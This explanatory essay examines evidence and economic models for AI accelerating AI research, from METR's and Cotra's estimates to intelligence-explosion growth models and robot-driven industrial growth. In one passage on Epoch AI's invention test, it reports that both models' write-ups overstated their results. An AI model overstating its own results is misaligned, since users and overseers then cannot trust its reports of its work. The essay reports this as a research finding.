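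Epoch AI's data fit this account. Three of its four measures of AI capability sped up after 2023, and the best fit gave reasoning models a separate line, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The shift to reasoning models would also explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes the other developers, some of whom had already made that shift.

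This account probably explains part of what happened in late 2025, and METR's view of that period is compatible with it, but it explains less of what came later. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models in METR's data do not fit that pattern. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, replots METR's points and finds that a jump at Mythos fits them quite well if the slope is also 1.63 times as steep afterwards. On that reading, the acceleration still lasts but is smaller.

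Another possible cause of the acceleration is more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because the chips used to test ideas are separate from the computing power that goes into the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will give them more chips to test them on. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. After allowing for the extra chips, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

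Part of this disagreement is about how to divide credit between AI and chips. If Anthropic supplied the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI also helped cause that growth, though it couldn't have done so without the chips. The distinction still matters for predicting the future, because an acceleration that needs a growing supply of chips will slow when that supply grows more slowly.

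### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra (2026) assumes that METR's factor of two is right and that better software explains it, and treats the capability index as a measure of effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency).

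If training compute grows by c doublings a year and algorithmic efficiency by a, effective compute grows by c + a doublings a year. To double that growth rate while c stays the same, algorithmic progress has to rise from a to 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times its old rate. Algorithms must therefore improve 3 times as fast if they and training compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the total. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

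Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that only labour has sped up beyond its old trend. In a Cobb-Douglas model, each then has an exponent of one half, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. For algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, labour must therefore be 4 to 9 times as productive (2² to 3²).

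Her last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. A company that moves twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of researchers is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide a larger boost each month to hold the new pace. Because AI has already been speeding up progress for several months, Cotra puts the boost needed today at perhaps 10 times. She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in every calendar day, which is more than a team of ten would do, since ten people get in one another's way.

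The answer depends heavily on which estimate one starts from. The table applies Cotra's method to METR's various estimates, assuming that chips and algorithms contributed equally in the past and leaving out the last step, about ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall progress, relative to before | Algorithmic progress needed | Research labour needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1× (lowest of METR's alternatives) | 1.2× | 1.4× |
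| 1.4× (all developers) | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 2.8× | 7.8× |
| 2.9× (highest of METR's alternatives) | 4.8× | 23× |

So the range of 1.1 to 2.9 becomes 1.4 to 23 for labour. Tadepalli's point about chips could also lower the figures. If Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute beyond the old trend, each number in the last column would halve.

Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, they voted with emoji that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The match is interesting but not much of a confirmation, given how far a small change in the assumptions moves Cotra's figure and how badly METR's programmers misjudged their own speed in 2025. (Whether a boost of this size can go on compounding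 is a separate question.)

### OpenAI's pretraining record

The AECI evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and relies on a benchmark score, but OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

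In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's private code. He wrote that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

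This break is dramatic, but it is very weak evidence about how much AI contributed to it. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains it without any research done by AI. For about two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then apply those two years of ordinary human research to a stock of chips that had kept growing. Loss would fall steeply during such a catch-up and more slowly afterwards. The steep part of the record covers less than a year, which is too short to distinguish a catch-up from a new trend.

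Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer makes the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he also publishes his own company's curve.

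Capability indexes do not show the same break. METR's researchers hypothesized in December that this is because models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem, a skill that loss does not measure (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Until somebody tests this, OpenAI's record is good evidence that the company's pretraining has sped up but weak evidence that AI research as a whole has.

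### When the task is to have the idea

Two tests in 2026 found that AI did not do well when left alone with a research problem, which might be surprising if it makes researchers several times faster.

Salvaggio's argument against self-improvement cites *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), an experiment with unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected the agents' results on both of the experiment's research questions.

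Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models had never seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

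Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, found nearly the opposite. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran them. They measured how much experiment compute it took to make progress. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus was 2.3 times as efficient. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

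Timing explains some of the disagreement. If efficiency doubles every three months, a model from half a year earlier would have been only about 0.6 times as efficient as the best expert. At that rate, a test from July is already old, and Anthropic's staff use models that nobody outside the company has tested.

The tests also set different standards. Epoch AI chose one of the successes from many researchers' attempts to find better training methods, so a typical researcher with the same few thousand dollars might well have failed to match it too. TasteVal compared Opus with people who had faced the same tasks, which is fairer, but the researchers had already decided that those eight tasks were worth doing. A model that is excellent at planning the next experiment could still be poor at finding a problem worth working on.

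That combination would also fit METR's assessment, which describes people doing research with a great deal of help from AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers told it of early signs of such contributions. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which takes little inspiration, and that ideas as important as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) come years apart. AI can speed up that routine a great deal and still fail at tasks that require invention.

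The tests of invention make Cotra's tenfold figure harder to believe. By Amdahl's law, a researcher can become ten times faster only if the work that AI doesn't speed up used to take a tenth of her time or less. Anthropic describes setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of the work, which would barely allow a tenfold speedup. If choosing problems and recognising dead ends used to take 30% of her time, and AI still doesn't help with them, she can become at most about 3.3 times faster. That is close to the labour figure corresponding to METR's estimate of 1.4.

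## Could improvement in software alone feed on itself?

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. The speed-up keeps growing if a company's AI improves more quickly than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and fades otherwise. To see whether software alone could keep it going, suppose AI does all the research and the company never gets another chip.

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, yet this loop has not led to runaway progress in chip design.

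Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the difference with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first of these, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the last. The two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, the third is quicker still, and an infinite series of doublings would finish eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers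 grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

### The growth model

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with the current algorithms. Let R be research effort. More effort makes S grow faster, and a higher S makes further growth harder, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. Leaving out a constant:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

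The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, software that is twice as good needs twice the effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. The economist Charles Jones published a model of this kind in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies.

Adding up the effort over time shows that S^β grows in proportion to the total effort so far. Each doubling of that total therefore produces 1/β doublings of S, so r, the returns to research, is 1/β.

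While people do the research, R rises only when the company hires. When AI does it on fixed chips, R rises in step with S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting S in place of R gives:

growth rate of S = S ÷ S^β = S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. Growth slows if r is below 1, and S doubles at a steady pace if r is exactly 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

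All this assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research, but researchers also need chips to run experiments. If labour and experiment compute each count for half of research input, as in the Cobb-Douglas models METR and Cotra used, and experiment compute is fixed, then R rises only with the square root of S. The growth rate becomes S^(1/2 − 1/r), so growth speeds up only if r exceeds 2.

| Case | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for five doublings, if the first takes a month |
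| --- | --- | --- |
| r = 1.5, effort rises in step with S | 0.79× | 3.3 months |
| r = 0.7, effort rises in step with S | 1.35× | 9.9 months |
| r = 1.5, labour is half of research input | 1.12× | 6.4 months |

In the first case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take less than five months. Economists call such growth explosive. No real system could double infinitely many times, so the model must break down at some point. The third case has the same r, but its growth is not explosive. More generally, growth accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share of research input is greater than 1.

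Software progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles out. At r = 0.7, if the first doubling in efficiency took a month, software would become 32 times as efficient in about ten months. Forethought guesses that this would roughly match a year of frontier AI progress in 2025, when companies were also adding chips.

### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If algorithms get three times as efficient each year and research effort also triples, r is 1.

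Efficiency is fairly easy to measure by comparing how much computing power different algorithms need to reach the same result, but effort is harder to measure. For image recognition, Forethought relied on an analysis by Epoch AI that used the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort. The central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same approach gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7%, so r was about 4.

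Forethought then adjusted for what these figures leave out. Improvements made after training multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which a measure of efficiency misses, might double it again. Forethought's best guess was then 1 to 4. Because the number of chips was also growing when the historical gains were made, Forethought cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world where that number is fixed. These adjustments are judgements, and they affect the result as much as the measurements do. The final range leaves the question open, because progress would clearly slow down at the low end and clearly accelerate at the high end.

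Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models in two ways. One method, based on counting published papers, gave a central estimate above 1, but counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The Transformer, for instance, uses a type of connection between layers that came largely from computer vision.

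Their second method used OpenAI's inputs after the release of ChatGPT. Each year, the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled. Compute seemed to account for about two-thirds of research spending. Weighting compute and staff by their shares of spending makes r just under 1. But if labour is only a third of research input, r has to exceed 3 for software improvement to feed on itself with a fixed supply of chips, and none of their central estimates was that high.

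The same correction would turn Forethought's estimate of 1 to 4 into about 0.3 to 1.3, which makes an explosion less likely but still possible. OpenAI's inputs also leave out academic research, which contributes to the company's work and has probably grown more slowly. Including it would raise the estimate of r.

### What a more capable model adds

Each new model is usually more capable as well as cheaper to run, and a count of AI researchers misses this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper led by an economist at METR, work with capability directly. They multiply three factors, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

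r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. The loop can maintain its pace only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

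Nobody has measured how much each point adds to productivity. As a rough check, the economists noted that Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which spread over those 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That is too little for progress to speed up, because a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold, and each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, as in the r = 0.7 example.

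That 9% is probably too high as an average. Staff tend to overestimate their gains, and they were judging their own output rather than the whole company's research. If labour is half of research input, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the total, and the figure drops to about 4%. But the average covers more than a year, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on the assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs still tripled each year, the tenfold estimate would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But inputs may also have grown more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July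 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

Two of the paper's authors wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". That judgement is a better guide than the gap between 9% and 15%, because the comparison is so easily reversed. A frontier developer could narrow the uncertainty by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one, then comparing how much research each team completed.

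### The shortage of experiment compute

The argument for a software explosion is weakest if AI labour can't replace experiments at all. In the square-root model, more labour still helps a little when the number of chips is fixed. But if each AI researcher needs a set number of chips, as each lorry driver needs a lorry, a company with all its chips in use gains nothing from another million researchers. Progress then depends on experiment compute alone, and no value of r is high enough to produce an explosion.

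Chips are important to AI research. By one estimate, only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other research.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new algorithm could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. In the growth model, the number of experiments a fixed stock of chips can run would then grow in step with S, as labour does, and the threshold would fall from 2 back to 1.

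More efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips only if experiments of a fixed size stay informative. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, the compute each experiment needs grows as fast as the savings. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data from leading AI companies. Labour could readily replace compute in the one that ignored the size of frontier AI models, but in the one that accounted for it, labour and compute were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back progress.

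The evidence is mixed on how much small experiments reveal about large models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Much of the past progress may therefore have come from algorithms that help only when run on more and more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that software might still improve without more chips. Companies looked for algorithms that suited large scales because they expected to have more chips every year, and an AI working with a fixed number of chips might look for different ones.

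Historical data can't settle this, because chips and staff grew together. Ho and Whitfill propose two tests. One would give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare how much they discover. The other would measure how often ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which is expensive because it ends with a frontier training run. A cheap but much weaker substitute would be to ask research managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

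### When other fields improve too

Holding chips fixed isolates the software loop, but companies will keep buying chips and chips will keep improving. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models several research sectors in which progress in one helps the others.

Software and chip design could sustain accelerating growth together even if neither could alone. Suppose that when software gets 1% better, software researchers add improvements 0.7% faster. That isn't enough to sustain acceleration, because the percentage growth rate rises only if the pace of improvement rises by more than 1%. Suppose chip design has the same weakness, but a 1% improvement in either field also speeds up progress in the other by 0.4%. When both fields get 1% better, progress in each speeds up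 by 1.1%, which is enough for their growth rates to rise.

For any number of sectors, one can arrange these responses in a matrix, or grid. Its largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the sectors amplify one another as a group, and growth becomes explosive if that eigenvalue exceeds 1. The economists also include money, since higher output pays for more research.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors were automated. Growth became infinite within six years, even with bottlenecks, as long as AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough. This is weak support for an explosion in software alone, because the simulation lets other fields improve and reinvests the proceeds. It shows that a software loop with r somewhat below 1 could still be part of an explosion. How fast the physical sectors could move is a separate question.

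### Waiting for training runs, and for one another

Training a frontier model can take months. If each generation of AI needs a new training run of that length, a company can complete only a few rounds of improvement a year, however clever its researchers are.

The best answer is that companies choose how long to train. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run that becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 10 to train a bigger model and the other factor of 3 to finish in under three weeks. If runs kept getting shorter like this, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to increase capability, so shorter runs could lower r. Developers could show how much this matters by publishing how long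 each generation took to train and how much of its improvement came without a new pretraining run.

Trammell (2026) makes a more general objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds no new ideas, unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods. In the standard model, adding enough researchers can make progress as fast as you like. In reality, some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and a million researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine what they find.

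Only so many researchers can usefully work at once, although better tools raise that limit. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the limit rises as fast as the research workforce, the usual result holds, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology improves, the explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may produce faster growth that never accelerates further. In that case, an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

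AI systems doing research should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately, which might greatly raise the limit on how many can usefully work at once. After that initial jump, raising the limit further would take continued work. Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, and seeing when the extra agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with different coordination tools would show how fast the limit can change.

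### Many copies of a weak researcher

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that quantity can't replace quality in AI research. The standard model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, which is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Efficiency gains are like adding more researchers of the same ability, so an AI that can't recognise dead ends would pursue more of them.

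Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers have long competed to train faster. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. If this pattern is general, buying more AI labour soon stops helping. Copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

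But even if models' judgement isn't yet good enough for an explosion, their capability is improving too. On TasteVal's tasks, the efficiency with which models choose experiments has doubled about every three months. A model that recognises dead ends can achieve more than many copies that don't, so better judgement could raise r above what past efficiency gains suggest. Models' failures at invention in Epoch AI's October test show that their judgement still has room to improve.

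Repeating the NanoGPT contest with each new model would be a good test. If each generation gets much further before it stalls, weak judgement is a temporary obstacle. If new models only reach the same point with fewer resources, it may be a lasting one. The contest has a clear score, though, so it can't show whether AI is getting better at choosing problems.

### Ceilings and Thorstad's case

Fixed hardware can do only so much, so r must eventually fall to zero. Some limits are already close. If the low-level code that runs on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. Fast progress on the easy parts of the work can also hide slow progress on the hard parts. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only the steps that make up half the cost of training, it can never cut the total cost by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt,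 which looks like the start of an explosion until the hard parts limit further progress.

The size of the change depends on how high the overall ceiling on software efficiency is. At r = 1.5, with a first doubling of one month, software would become a thousand times as efficient in about four and a half months. A ceiling at ten thousand times the starting efficiency would therefore not prevent an enormous change. Forethought sees no reason to expect the ceiling to be just above human level. It notes that a child learns with far less computation than developers will probably use to train the first fully automated researchers. This is a reason to expect room for improvement, but it doesn't show how to achieve it.

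The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these doubts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require growth to keep accelerating over a very long range, which he thinks is unusual enough to need strong evidence. He argues that defenders of the claim have not supplied that evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect the opposite: ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and physical limits constrain growth.

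His best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to sustain this pace as in the early 1970s. That increase is only about four doublings of effort, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so r for chips was around 5. The example therefore doesn't support Thorstad's conclusion by itself, because r can stay far above 1 even as ideas get much harder to find. However, the same study implies an r of only about a third for the American economy as a whole. The disagreement comes down to whether AI software is more like chips or more like the rest of the economy.

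Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. But this argument depends on the units used to measure performance. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score ten times as high, so linear growth in rating can mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. The Epoch index likewise rises by a constant number of points per doubling of compute, but each point may multiply research output. The trial of a new model against an old one would also test Thorstad's objection, because it measures research instead of intelligence.

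His demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. The compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is more than nine doublings of efficiency. But companies were adding chips and staff throughout, so nobody has seen how long the doublings take when only the AI systems doing the research improve. A frontier developer could find out by keeping one research group's chips and staff fixed for a year, letting it use each new model as it arrived, and timing the doublings.

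## How fast could change spread to laboratories, factories and robots?

If AI research sped up sharply, other fields would follow at different speeds. The pace of science would depend on how long it takes to test an idea, and the pace of industry on how long it takes to build the machines. An AI system that rewrites a program can test within minutes whether the new version is better, but one that designs a drug has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

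### Answers that a computer can check

In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo the first.

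One counterexample is enough to disprove this. It must be a rule with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place, so the starting point can't be recovered from the result. Mathematicians had failed to find one for 87 years, but a computer can check a proposed counterexample in moments by calculating the determinant and applying the rule to both points.

When answers are easy to check, as in programming, a model can make thousands of wrong guesses and developers can use the results to train it. Proof-checking languages such as Lean extend this to longer mathematical arguments, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in them. No program can predict as reliably whether a new alloy will crack after ten years in a bridge.

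Public records partly support this. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected data on discoveries up to August 2026 and looked for a change of pace around January, whether or not anyone had credited AI. The sharpest change was in security flaws. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the web's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Attackers have not kept up so far. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws attackers were known to be using rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of reported flaws rose 45%.

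METR checked five well-known lists of open problems in mathematics and found three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. It called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is stronger now, because in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of those lists.

METR found no clear acceleration in a third area, the efficiency of algorithms. It tracked seven measures, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and record times in the NanoGPT contest. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, so easy checking seems to make fast progress possible without guaranteeing it. METR suggests several possible reasons for the lack of clear acceleration: people may have spent far more on AI that looks for security flaws, some problems may be harder for AI, and AI companies may be keeping their efficiency gains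 secret.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure progress and can exaggerate the speed of change. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, about twice as many as in January. *How AI Could Slow Scientific Progress* uses an example from geology to show why more papers don't necessarily mean more progress. Geologists once tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of papers based on that idea would have achieved what the theory of plate tectonics did.

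### When the experiment sets the pace

Some experiments involve waits that cleverer AI and more computing power cannot shorten. If a human cell divides once a day, a biologist who needs a thousand times as many cells has to wait ten days. A trial that tests whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes at least five years.

AI can still help by choosing better experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, but each trial would take as long as before, so the first of these drugs would still be years away.

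Automated laboratories address a different delay, the time between experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using the model GPT-5 to seek a cheaper way to make a protein with machinery taken from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's robots mixed them and measured the protein, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to produce than with the best earlier method.

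People still loaded the ingredients and improved the robots' procedures, and the team reported the saving for only one protein. The task also suited AI unusually well, because there were no cells to grow and every mixture gave a number that the model could try to improve on, much like a program's running time when AI tries to make it faster.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research group, used an AI system called Robin to direct people instead of robots. Robin read the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, proposed a way to treat it, and suggested drugs to test on cells. People ran the tests, and Robin analysed the data and suggested the next round. It chose ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months from idea to paper, but it did not test whether ripasudil helps patients, which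 is the slow and expensive part.

Projects like these are still unusual. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, *The 2026 AI Index Report*, the list of AI discoveries that experiments have confirmed "remains short".

### From human hands to robot factories

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to begin with an arrangement like Robin's, in which AI does the thinking and people do the physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the development of the industrial feedback loop into three stages.

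In the first, AI directs human labour. An apprentice electrician might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI system that has watched thousands of electricians tells her which cable to cut. Another AI system could plan the whole building site, so that she never waits for a plasterer. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold by multiplying three gains:

- Manual workers become about 2 times as productive. In studies of single firms, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
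- Firms become about 3 times as productive, because AI could run the average firm as well as the top ones.
- The number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs and the people who held them move to physical work.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The threefold gain for firms looks too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more per unit of input than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could improve, such as management, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement error.

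If better management raised output by about 15% instead of threefold, Forethought's total would fall from 12-fold to less than fivefold. This is a rough correction because the two sources measure productivity differently. Doubling the number of manual workers would also require more tools and workplaces, which would take time to build. But even a fivefold rise would be enormous, since the American economy took roughly half a century after 1960 to grow that much.

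In the second stage, robots replace human physical labour. A set of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the robots that run those machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Growth would then no longer depend on how many people are available, but on how long it takes to double the stock of robots and other machines. Forethought's main estimate of this doubling time is about a year at first, though its appendix concludes with a looser "a few years".

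American manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value that year. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as its physical capital is worth. Better management by AI might halve that time.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. If it works around the clock at the pace of a very good worker, it does the work of six average labourers, worth about $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. The number of robots would probably take longer than that to double, because a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. A factory owner who expects ten years of production can spread the cost of the factory over that period. Doubling the number of robots in months would mean paying for new factories almost at once, so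 Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years, before allowing for cheaper AI labour.

The doubling time would then shrink as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a certain number of times, and Forethought expects the growth rate of robots to double after between one and five doublings. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the stock of robots would be 8 times as large after three years. The next three doublings would take half a year each, so the stock would be 64 times as large after four and a half years.

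The third stage is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines build objects from atoms and molecules. Forethought suggests that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks, based on how fast living things multiply. Populations of some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats double in about six weeks. The third stage is by far the most speculative. Living things show that fast copying is possible, but a fruit fly only makes more fruit flies, and nobody has built a tiny machine that can make whatever its designer wants.

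### How long an economy takes to copy itself

Binder's 2026 studies examine the second stage in much more detail, using input-output tables, in which a government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way could grow.

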